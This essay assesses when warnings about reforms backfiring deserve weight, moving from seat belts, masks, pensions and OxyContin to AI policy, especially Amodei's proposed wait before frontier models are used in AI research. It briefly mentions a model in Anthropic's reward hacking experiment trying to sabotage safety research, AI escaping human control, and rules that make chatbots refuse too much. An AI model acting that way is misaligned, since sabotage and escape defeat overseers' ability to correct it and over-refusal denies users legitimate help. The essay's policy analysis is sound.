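Economists later tested one of the forecasts that Faust quotes. In 2009 Congress was debating a bill to limit certain credit card fees and lending practices, and Representative Spencer Bachus said he believed it would cut off credit to some people and make it more expensive for everyone. His warning was better than most because it named a mechanism and a group of victims, but it was wrong. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) found that the limits on fees reduced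 borrowing costs by about 1.6 per cent of balances a year, and by more than 5 per cent for people with weak credit records, with no offsetting rise in interest charges and no fall in lending.

### Seat belts, masks and pensions

Estimating how often warnings are right takes many such tests. Economists and public health researchers have done most of them on risk compensation.

The best-known study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). American rules of the 1960s required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without this equipment. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a projection of the earlier trend and found that the rules had not reduced them. He also found some evidence that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians were dying, as one would expect if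 drivers had become more reckless.

That puts the offset ratio k at about 1. However, reckless driving did not account for all of the missing benefit. Peltzman also thought that people would have bought some of the equipment without a law. This lowers D, the direct benefit of the rules, but has nothing to do with backfire.

Later research was more favourable to seat belts. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data on belt use in each American state as the laws came in. They found that belt use reduced deaths overall, though by well below the government's estimate, and found no significant evidence of the more careless driving that critics had predicted. On the narrow question of belts, I give this study more weight than Peltzman's because it tracks belt use directly and doesn't rely on an old trend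 to estimate what deaths would have been.

In 2020, some health officials had the same worry about masks, fearing that people who wore them would stop washing their hands or keeping their distance. Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* Six experiments, covering more than 2,000 households, had measured hand hygiene alongside mask-wearing. People with masks did not seem to wash their hands less, and in two of the experiments they reported washing them more. The reviewers suggested that the idea of risk compensation might be more dangerous than risk compensation itself, because it delays useful measures. The evidence on bicycle helmets is similar. In a 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 18 of 23 studies found no support for the theory that helmets make cyclists take more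 risks, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

Besides washing their hands less, people might compensate for wearing masks by going out more. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used location data from mobile devices and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after mask orders, and went to restaurants more. They could not say how much of the masks' benefit this cancelled. So people do sometimes react as the theory predicts, but this doesn't show that the reaction outweighs the protection.

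Sunstein's survey covers nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others or making them expensive. He reports that some nudges have very large effects, many have modest ones, and some have none. He says perversity, where a nudge produces the opposite of what its designers wanted, is rare. Sunstein helped invent the idea of nudging, so he is not a neutral judge, but he does include the failures.

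His most interesting example is automatic enrolment in American workplace pensions. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that it has often reduced total saving, because employers set the default contribution as low as 3 per cent of pay and many people never change it. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of a firm's 100 workers would join the pension by themselves and contribute 6 per cent. Automatic enrolment raises membership by half, to 90. The 30 newcomers contribute 3 per cent each, which adds 90 points of saving. But if 35 of the original 60 now accept the default too, they each save 3 points less, which removes 105. The offset ratio is 105/90, or about 1.17, so total saving falls.

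The firm could fix this by raising the default. Bubb and Pildes prefer compulsory saving, so their warning about a perverse effect is an argument for stronger intervention, not for leaving people alone.

### When people can switch to a substitute

Reforms seem to do worse when they block something that people badly want and can get in another form. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, changed the pills to make them harder to crush and inject. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that each opioid death this prevented was replaced by a heroin death, an offset ratio of about 1. Later work by Powell and Pacula linked the change to a rise in deaths from fentanyl and other drugs in the places where people had misused OxyContin most, which suggests that the long-run ratio may have been higher.

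The contrast with seat belts makes sense because a driver wearing a belt gains little from driving recklessly, while someone addicted to a painkiller has a strong reason to look for another drug, and dealers have a strong reason to supply it. Warnings about displacement should therefore start with a higher probability than warnings about complacency. For AI, the claim that developers will move abroad deserves more weight than the claim that users will become careless because a model has passed a test. The comparison has limits, because heroin was already on sale in 2010, whereas a developer would need chips, power and a couple of years to replace an American data centre.

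### What the samples can tell us about AI

These cases are not a random sample. Researchers mostly study measures that governments adopted, after officials had rejected some of the worst ideas. Journals also prefer striking results. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published trials of nudges with the full records of two American organisations that run such trials for governments. Nudges raised the targeted behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 in the full records. A similar preference for surprising results could make perverse effects look more common than they are, while a preference for successful ones could hide them.

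The size of the harm matters as well as how often the warnings are right. If 99 safety measures each prevent one unit of harm and the hundredth causes 200, then 99 per cent of the warnings against them would be wrong, but the world would be better off with none of the measures. People who fear that a badly designed AI pause could cause a catastrophe are worried about a case like the hundredth, as are people who fear that AI itself could cause one. We can't judge either fear just by how rarely measures such as seat belts and pension plans backfire.

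AI's own record is too short to supply a better rate. California's SB 53 is less than a year old, and New York barely enforced its hiring law. The finding about chatbots in a Turkish school is solid, but a handful of studies known for their striking results can't show how often interventions backfire. The other fields offer a starting estimate. Full offsets seem to be unusual when people merely feel safer, and a real possibility when they can get the same thing elsewhere. Evidence about the particular AI measure should move that estimate quickly.

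### The critics' case against Hirschman

The historian Jerry Muller reviewed Hirschman's book in 1991 under the title *Albert Hirschman's Rhetoric of Recrimination*. In a later essay, *What Is Conservative Social and Political Thought?*, Muller (1997) interprets conservative warnings about reform. He points out that unanticipated consequences are one of the main subjects of modern social science, not just a conservative concern. Liberals tend to stress the welcome ones, such as the benefits of a competitive market, while conservatives stress the harmful ones and offer an explanation for them.

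The explanation is that institutions have latent functions, meaning useful effects that nobody intended and that people may not notice until they stop. Reformers see the harm a practice does but miss these benefits. Muller's example is Justus Möser, a German writer of the 1770s, who opposed government measures to remove the social penalties for being born outside marriage. Möser didn't deny that the penalties were hard on the children, but he thought that removing them would weaken the incentive to marry, and that much else depended on marriage.

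If Muller is right, the repetition that made Hirschman suspicious has an innocent explanation. Old institutions would often have hidden uses, so people who look for them would keep finding the same kind of trouble, just as a doctor may often give the same diagnosis because the disease is common. One can think Möser was wrong about illegitimate children and still accept that the form of his argument is sound.

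Muller's argument applies better to some AI disputes than to others. Conservatives treat an institution's long survival as evidence that it meets a need. The companies that build frontier models are too new to have much evidence of that kind, so the argument gives little reason not to regulate them. It applies much better to the practices that AI replaces. Homework is useful because of the effort it takes, though pupils may see it as a way of producing answers. The Turkish pupils lost that benefit when a chatbot produced the answers for them. Routine programming may similarly train the people who later review difficult code.

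Raymond Boudon, a French sociologist who had written a book on perverse effects, disagreed with Hirschman in a 1992 article whose title asks whether rhetoric is reactionary. There is good reason to doubt that these forms of argument belong to reactionaries, since the three theses together cover almost every bad result a critic could predict, as the blogger on Hirschman's book observes. A commenter on the blog shows how easily the other side can use them against restrictions on abortion, arguing that the restrictions will be futile because women will travel, perverse because women will go to unsafe providers, and a threat to women's equality even if they work.

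The formula D(1 − k) − C shows why this happens. Anyone who thinks the total is negative must believe that the direct benefit is small, that reactions cancel most of it, or that the cost to other things is large. We therefore learn nothing new by finding that an objection to an AI law fits one of Hirschman's headings, because almost any objection to the law's effects would fit one.

Hirschman can be partly defended, because most of the writers he mocked were generalising from one case to a law of history, as Adam Müller did with the French Revolution, rather than forecasting the effects of one reform. The presumption against such warnings is strong when someone says that regulation always backfires, but much weaker when someone says that a safety floor of 0.40 on the specialist will lead the developer to stop investing.

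The political theorist John Dunn admired Hirschman's book, but argues in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991) that it misclassifies its leading example, Burke's argument about the French Revolution. According to Dunn, Burke's main claim was that rebuilding the whole French state on democratic lines would destroy the civil rights people already had, not that granting civil rights would produce tyranny. This is closer to jeopardy than to perversity, and Dunn notes that Burke was right in the short term. Dunn considers jeopardy the more widely applicable and more compelling argument, and says that warnings of all three kinds can be urgent.

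There is a further problem with drawing a frequency from Hirschman's cases, which is that he took them from reforms that lasted. Universal suffrage and the welfare state are still with us, so the people who opposed them look foolish. Americans who warned that banning alcohol would enrich criminals were making a perversity argument too, and their country repealed the ban in 1933. Few people would now think of putting them in a book about reactionaries. (Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, also thinks that Hirschman needed a better definition of reaction.)

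### Hirschman's reply

Hirschman revisited the book in *The Rhetoric of Reaction – Two Years Later* (1993), which draws in part on his answer to Boudon. He made concessions on jeopardy in particular. He discussed countries where one achievement got in the way of the next. The Soviet Union and its satellites, for example, built up heavy industry but never went on to give consumers what they wanted. Hirschman still thought that a country with two conflicting aims, such as growth and equality, could sometimes advance by pursuing first one and then the other, like a boat tacking against the wind.

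In an essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman advised reformers to take the standard objections seriously, since opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. When American officials were considering whether to take child support directly from absent fathers' wages, for example, somebody circulated a memorandum listing everything that might go wrong. Fathers might press women to have abortions, take jobs that paid in cash, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought the list was worth having, but he also thought that being able to imagine a reaction is very little evidence of how many people will react that way.

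This point matters more now that anyone can ask a language model for fifty ways a testing law might go wrong and get them in seconds. A longer list does not make the law more likely to fail. Hirschman advised people to stop searching for problems when another hour of searching is unlikely to be worthwhile, and to remember that they cannot foresee the remedies for those problems either.

### The stock arguments of reformers

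While writing the book, Hirschman noticed that reformers had bad habits that matched those of their opponents. Where a critic says a reform will endanger an earlier achievement, the reformer says all good things go together. Where the critic says nothing can change, the reformer says history is on his side. Where the critic says acting will make things worse, the reformer says disaster will follow unless we act at once.

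Vice President Kamala Harris gave a clear AI example of the first in London in November 2023, when she said that she and President Biden "reject the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Hirschman had singled out the phrase "false choice" thirty years earlier. The two goals are sometimes compatible, as in Laufer and colleagues' model, where a minimum safety standard set at the right level makes the product safer and both companies richer. But the fall in new apps after Europe's data protection law suggests that the goals sometimes conflict, and a politician who denies any trade-off has no reason to look for the version of a law that does the least harm. Hirschman worried more that people who are sure a reform has no downsides will attack whatever gets in its way.

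Sam Altman argued as if history were on his side in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), an essay that calls the coming technological revolution "unstoppable". The essay proposes a tax on large companies and land that would share the proceeds of AI among all citizens. The tax might be a good idea, but the word "unstoppable" partly takes the place of evidence. Altman presents the building of the technology as inevitable, though it is a decision in which his own company had a large part, and leaves the public to decide only how to divide the gains. This is the inevitability claim from the Senate hearings, but with an optimistic conclusion.

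The appeal to imminent disaster is harder to judge. In a March 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of advanced AI, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs because he expected that everyone on Earth would otherwise die. To enforce the halt, he wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war. AI's promoters make a similar appeal when they argue that America must build faster or lose to China. Their argument closely resembles one from the Cold War on Hirschman's list, that rich countries had to send aid to poor ones or lose them to the Soviet Union.

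Hirschman thought the warning of disaster was the easiest argument for reformers to give up. They could defend higher spending on the poor as just, without warning of revolution. But in all his examples, disaster was an extra reason for something the reformer already wanted. Yudkowsky's only reason for a halt is the disaster he predicts, so he can't drop the prediction and keep the proposal. A forecast of disaster can also be true even though many others have been false. A reviewer in the conservative magazine Chronicles gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who lost mainland China after failing to carry out land reform there and spent the rest of his life on Taiwan.

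An advocate of a halt can give up the part of the argument that Hirschman most disliked, the idea that an emergency makes the consequences of acting irrelevant. Yudkowsky does compare consequences, since he thinks extinction is both worse than a nuclear war and the likely result of carrying on. His willingness to risk a war depends on that estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, and thinks a halt might only move the work somewhere less careful, could use the same reasoning to oppose the air strike.

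## Telling a substantive warning from one that would block any choice

Yudkowsky and the people who would oppose his air strikes disagree about probabilities, so new evidence could change either side's mind. But evidence can't weaken an objection that applies equally to every proposal. F. M. Cornford, a Cambridge classicist, collected several such objections in *Microcosmographia Academica* (1908), a satirical guide for young academics who hope to get something done. His Principle of Unripe Time is that people should not do what they think is right, because the right moment has not yet arrived. His Principle of the Dangerous Precedent is that they should not do something admittedly right, for fear that they will lack the courage to do right in a later case that only looks similar. Cornford concludes that "nothing should ever be done for the first time", because any unfamiliar action is either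 wrong or a dangerous precedent.

That argument proves too much. Every custom it protects was once new, so it would have prevented the customs as well.

People who want more caution can make the same mistake. A strong precautionary principle requires governments to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and acting is expensive. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that nobody can follow this principle, because every option carries some possible risk. It forbids releasing a powerful AI model, which might cause a catastrophe. It also forbids a pause, which might put careless developers ahead or delay a cure for cancer, and even leaving things as they are. In Sunstein's view, people who find the principle helpful have usually noticed only some of the risks.

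Weaker versions avoid this objection. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 summit on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That removes one excuse for doing nothing, but governments still have to compare the options. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided the precautions don't create catastrophic risks of their own. This proviso matters for AI because Belrose thinks enforcing a worldwide pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

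### Unknown effects on both sides

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that people can foresee only a tiny part of what their actions cause, so they have almost no basis for judging actions by all their consequences.

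Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these unknown effects cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would. He could therefore ignore both possibilities and act on what he could foresee, which was her death if he didn't spare her.

The same reasoning applies to a warning that "something unforeseen may go wrong". Let V be the foreseeable benefit of acting and L the loss from an unforeseen disaster. If the disaster has probability q₁ when people act and q₀ when they don't, the expected value of acting rather than not acting is

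V − (q₁ − q₀)L.

Suppose V is 10 and L is 1,000. If the chance of disaster is 2 per cent either way, the answer is still 10, however large L is. If a critic can show that acting raises the chance to 4 per cent, the answer falls to −10. The critic therefore has to give a reason why q₁ is higher than q₀. Pointing out that q₁ is above zero is not enough, because q₀ is above zero too.

A mechanism gives a reason to expect a particular harm from an intervention rather than an equally likely benefit. Laufer and colleagues show that a weak safety floor on the specialist lets the developer stop investing in safety, an effect that occurs only with the law. To argue that an equally likely benefit would offset this harm, a critic would need a mechanism for the benefit too.

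Often there are good reasons to expect an intervention to help and good reasons to expect it to backfire. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. A pause in AI development gives safety researchers more time but also gives rivals a chance to catch up, and these effects don't cancel just because both are uncertain. Someone has to estimate them, and the estimates may still be too vague to show whether a pause would help.

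The bare warning has one respectable form. A random change to a working machine will usually make it worse, since there are more ways to break it than to improve it. Muller's conservatives believe that an institution that has survived for a long time has done so because it serves some hidden purpose. If so, an unfamiliar reform is more likely to do unforeseen harm than unforeseen good. The companies that build frontier models are too young for this argument to apply to them.

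### The reversal test when the status quo is moving

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect an irrational preference for the status quo in debates about drugs or treatments that might make people more intelligent. Someone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad overall should say whether lowering it would be good. If both changes would be bad, the present level must be about the best one, which would be a remarkable coincidence without some explanation. Bostrom and Ord allow for several explanations. For example, the transition itself might have drawbacks, or evolution might already have found a good balance. A critic who has no explanation may prefer the present level simply because it is the present one.

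The test needs a quantity that can go up or down. For AI, a natural choice is the pace at which models become more capable. A person who opposes slowing down should say whether speeding up would be good. Some people think it would, and they pass the test because they are not defending the status quo. Others think both a slower and a faster pace would be worse, and they should explain why the current pace is right.

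The difficulty is that the current speed keeps changing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Someone who thought the old pace was about right should now favour slowing Anthropic by half, unless something else has changed. A proper answer would be that Anthropic's rivals have sped up as much, but that is a claim someone can check.

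When a technology's development speeds up without any change in the law, "leaving things alone" can mean keeping the current laws and letting it accelerate, or passing new laws to hold its speed constant. Both sides can therefore claim to defend the status quo, and the reversal test is uninformative until a critic says whether the laws or the speed should stay fixed.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal, which helps when moving to a new position would itself have drawbacks. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to lower people's intelligence and that doctors prevent this with a treatment that permanently raises it. Once the water is clean again, people will be more intelligent than before. If nobody would then want to reduce their intelligence to the old level, the earlier objection to raising it was probably bias. One could similarly ask whether critics of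 an AI law would bother to repeal it if it had been in force for years.

### A mechanism and an estimate of its size

A useful warning specifies who will react, what they will do and why they would not have done it anyway. "Small developers will withdraw apps because compliance costs more than they earn" includes all three details, which are missing from "Regulation stifles innovation". Janßen and colleagues could test the warning about small developers by asking them whether they had withdrawn apps for that reason.

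The critic also needs to estimate how large the effect will be, because a mechanism can be real and still too small to matter. Drivers with seat belts may be slightly less careful, but this is no reason to remove the belts. The estimate can be a wide range. If a critic says that reactions will cancel between 10 and 60 per cent of a rule's benefit, reformers at least learn that the critic doesn't expect the rule to be futile. A critic who won't exclude any outcome, from reactions having no effect to their reversing the benefit entirely, has not yet said much about the rule.

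A law's sponsors should likewise be able to say which accidents it would prevent, roughly how many, and how.

### A real alternative

People who find a fault in something often assume that the alternative would be better. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach", because it compares a real arrangement with an ideal one. Zhang's *Nirvana AI Governance* applies Demsetz's three versions of the mistake to AI rules.

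The first mistake is to think the grass is always greener on the other side. Some people argue that a human should check an AI's decisions because AI makes mistakes, but they never examine how many mistakes the human will make. The second is to assume that there is a "free lunch". Zhang's example is a Chinese rule on generative AI that forbids so much content that, in Zhang's view, providers would make their chatbots refuse too much. The third is to imagine that people could be different. Policies may demand that an AI system fully explain its decisions, although nobody expects this of a judge or a doctor, whose stated reasons may not be the real ones.

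Zhang mostly uses these points against regulation, but they apply equally to its critics. Comparing a flawed AI law with an industry that makes itself safe is not useful. Zhang comes close to this in claiming that AI companies under sufficient market pressure will keep reducing the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". That is plausible for faults that annoy customers, but much less so for risks that customers can't see or that fall mainly on other people.

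An intervention should therefore be compared with what would probably happen without it. For a law, that might be a worse law next year, as LawAI suggests about the bills in California and New York. For an AI tool in a clinic, it is the doctor working without the tool on a day with a normal number of patients.

### Side benefits as well as side effects

In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued that people who analyse health and environmental rules look hard for harmful side effects and tend to ignore beneficial ones. This biases their analyses against regulation, even if every harm they find is real.

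Clean air rules are an example of what such an analysis can miss. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to reduce air pollution. The converters also removed most of the carbon monoxide from exhaust, so fewer people died of poisoning in garages and parked cars. Joshua Mott and colleagues estimated in *National Vehicle Emissions Policies and Practices and Declining US Carbon Monoxide-Related Mortality* (2002) that this may have prevented about 11,700 accidental deaths by 1998.

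The offset ratio k can be negative for this reason, but people who look only for offsetting effects will never find that it is. Anyone who counts the developers who might leave a country because of a testing law should also count the developers elsewhere who might copy the tests. The same applies to AI enthusiasts, who may count the hours a tool saves but not the hours reviewers spend on its output.

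### A prediction that could fail, and a chance to fix the design

No evidence could have disproved Adam Müller's law about all revolutions. In a better warning, the speaker states what will happen, to whom and by when. Representative Bachus's forecast about credit cards was at least specific enough for economists to test, and they found it false.

Merton's account of predictions implies that legislators may heed a warning and so prevent the harm. The prediction should therefore be conditional: if the law passes as drafted, a named harm will exceed a named level within two years.

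The drafters can then ask whether a different design would meet the objection. Raising the default contribution would stop automatic enrolment from reducing pension savings, and covering the developer as well as the specialist would stop the weak safety floor from backfiring. Objections like these support an amendment. If the critic opposes the amended version just as strongly, the drafters can reasonably suspect that the stated objection was never the main one.

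Proposing a redesign can become a way to avoid doing anything. Cornford recommended the Alternative Proposal for this purpose, observing that once three or more alternatives are under discussion, there will probably be a majority against each of them. A critic who proposes a better version should therefore say whether the original would still be better than doing nothing.

A warning can do badly on all of these tests and still be true. Some past disasters caused harm that nobody could have estimated beforehand. The tests help people decide how much to give up because of a warning, and a vague warning justifies giving up less than a specific one backed by evidence.

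### When demands for evidence cause delay

These tests could be used to stop any reform or silence any critic, because someone can always ask for a better estimate. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They compare recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when industries used similar language to play down the urgency and delay regulation.

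How much evidence to demand depends on how much harm waiting would do. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some practice does 30 units of harm a year, and a rule that would stop it has drawbacks equal to 1 unit of harm a year. The rule prevents 3 units of expected harm, so it is worth having. A legislator who insists on being 95 per cent sure will reject it, which adds a net 2 units of expected harm for every year that the research takes. The same reasoning applies to warnings about the rule. If there were also a 10 per cent chance that the rule itself would do 30 units of harm a year, it would be foolish to ignore that risk just because nobody had proved the harm would occur.

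New technology makes the problem worse. The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people don't learn its effects until it is entrenched and hard to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many risks of generative AI have become apparent only after its wide release.

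The people who ask for evidence may be the ones who hold it. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which may well be right. But outsiders can't produce figures that a company keeps secret, so a legislator can infer very little about whether AI is speeding up AI research from the lack of public proof.

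Casper and his co-authors recommend policies that produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. An honest request for evidence differs from a stalling tactic in that the person making it can say what result would change their mind, who should collect the data, and what should happen in the meantime. Someone who asks for more evidence but opposes every rule that would provide it is probably stalling.

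### Amodei's proposed wait

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI would mean, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want and supporters claim benefits that would never appear. Amodei's waiting period is specific enough to avoid most of this confusion.

Amodei (2026) proposed the wait as one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A company that had trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait substantially longer.

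Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Companies already use AI in their research, so a law has to draw the line somewhere short of full recursive self-improvement. The wait would slow the cycle by keeping the newest model out of it while evaluators could study the model.

The warning against the proposal is that a rival not bound by the rule, most obviously a Chinese developer, would use its new models immediately and catch up. If that rival were less careful, the wait would increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

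Both the proposal and the warning have a mechanism. Lifland and colleagues report METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so removing the best model from the research should slow that research down. The warning is that a Chinese company would have no legal duty to wait. These reasons don't cancel each other out, unlike the vaguer claims that interfering with such an important technology might end badly, or that a much stronger model might do something terrible.

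### How much ground a rival could gain

Better chips would contribute little, about 5 to 7 per cent more computing power for the same budget at the rate Belrose assumed.

Progress in the models is much faster. METR measures it by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend in which the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A rival that kept to this trend for m months would multiply its time horizon by 2^(m/3.6), which is about 1.5 for two months and 1.8 for three.

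This is an upper bound on how much ground American developers could lose in a single wait, because it assumes that the rival moves at the pace of the world's best models while the Americans make no progress. The first assumption is generous to a rival that is short of chips. The second is false, because a company could keep training models during the wait and use its previous model for research.

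Suppose a company works 1.7 times as fast with its previous AI model as it would without AI, and twice as fast with its new one. If it has to wait 60 days for the new model, it does the equivalent of 102 days' unaided work in that time instead of 120. It can make up the missing 18 days' work in nine days with the new model, so in this invented example the wait sets it back nine days rather than 60.

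The time horizon figures may also exaggerate what the rival gains. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that AI reliably completes far shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than METR's trend would suggest, and that the length of those tasks at OpenAI grew more slowly than the trend from June to October. Real research is messier than METR's tasks. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

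But a law would delay every major new model, and the delays add up. Researchers would get each model a little later for use in building the next one, and since later models speed up research more, waiting for them would slow research more. Two groups have estimated the total delay using models of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to a later stage |
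|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | About 4 weeks, to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days, to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (Lifland, for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days, to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months, to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |

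Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The results are medians of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

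Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei himself thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A total delay of 3.5 to 5 months would therefore use up about 30 to 80 per cent of that lead, if China lost no time itself. On METR's trend, a rival's time horizon would grow by a factor of 2 to 2.6 during the delay, which is more than the bound for a single wait. So the warning describes a serious drawback, but it does not show that the United States would lose its lead. That would happen only if the lead were unusually short or the agency made the waits much longer.

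### How much safety the wait could buy

The size of the benefit also matters, and the proposal is weaker on this point. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They calculate that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

The value of a four-month delay depends on how fast safety research progresses. In Gan's main scenario, a year's research multiplies the danger of catastrophe by about 0.36. At that rate, a delay of 126 days would reduce a 20 per cent danger to about 14 per cent. If a year's research removed only 5 per cent of the danger, the same delay would reduce it to about 19.6 per cent.

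Suppose the narrower lead makes a careless rival 10 percentage points more likely to build the most powerful AI first, and that the rival's doing so would add 30 percentage points to the danger. The narrower lead then adds an expected 3 percentage points of danger. If safety research is fast, the wait removes 6 points and adds 3, an offset ratio of a half. If research is slow, the wait removes less than half a point and still adds 3, so it backfires badly.

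All of these numbers except the delay and Gan's rate of research are invented, but they show where the disagreement is. People who oppose the wait because of China should have some view of how much more dangerous a Chinese lead would be, and supporters should have some view of what researchers would achieve in four months.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of testing each model before it starts work on its successor, and that benefit doesn't depend on the total delay. If a model had learned to sabotage safety research, as the model in Anthropic's reward hacking experiment tried to do, two months of testing might reveal it in time. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this would happen.

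### The wait compared with its alternatives

A critic who worries about China should compare the proposal with an industry that doesn't wait, whose models foreign developers can still steal or learn from. The critic should also judge it as part of Amodei's recommended package, which includes tighter export controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that there are other ways to slow China down and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If the controls delayed Chinese developers by four months, the gap would be about the same after the wait as before it.

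The proposal also faces the opposite criticism, that it does too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes to slow down, but Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. Häggström is especially scornful of the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted by itself. If there are six more generations of models before AI escapes human control, six such waits would add up to a delay of 84 days.

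That comparison is fair because Anthropic could stop, but stopping has to pass the same tests. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly those competitors took over the work, and he gives no figure for that.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something in between. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and a 15 per cent cap would move most of it from making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by a year, which they still don't think would be enough.

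A one-year delay could use up the whole American lead. The warning about China is therefore stronger against people who reject Amodei's wait as too weak, and they need a better answer to it. Lifland proposes negotiating with China during a domestic pause and, if the talks fail, resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### Who else would the wait slow down?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well, because there would be weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. If half of China's progress came from copying, a four-month American delay might narrow the gap by only two months. The true share is unknown but surely above zero, so critics who warn that China gains a month for every month American companies lose overstate how much the gap would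 narrow.

The wait could also give foreign developers an advantage, which its supporters could easily miss. Amodei's wording would prevent the new model from being used to improve future frontier models, but the company could still sell it. A foreign developer could then buy access and use the model in its own research while the company that built it had to wait. The law could prevent this by restricting such customers for the same period, though that would require identifying them.

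### Predictions and a voluntary trial

The critics could predict that within two years of the law, the gap between the best American and Chinese models, measured in months on an independent index, would shrink more than it would have without the law. A fall of four or five months would fit their warning. If the gap stayed the same or widened, the warning would look exaggerated, although export controls would also be changing and might explain the result.

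Supporters should predict that, during the wait, testers will find problems that change what companies do with their models. If the first five or six waits produced no such change, the main benefit would be the delay itself, and a cap on computing power might provide more delay.

Anthropic's voluntary wait could provide some early evidence. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period may get longer. Lifland thinks the experiment is also useful as practice.

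Anthropic has also delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh, so nobody will be able to attribute a change in its pace to the wait alone. But the company could publish what its testers found in those 14 days and whether it acted on their findings.

### Redesigning the wait

Several objections to the wait would support a better design. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), describes a version in which the developer files a digital fingerprint of a model with an auditor and can then use that model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release a specific model early to deal with a specific incident.

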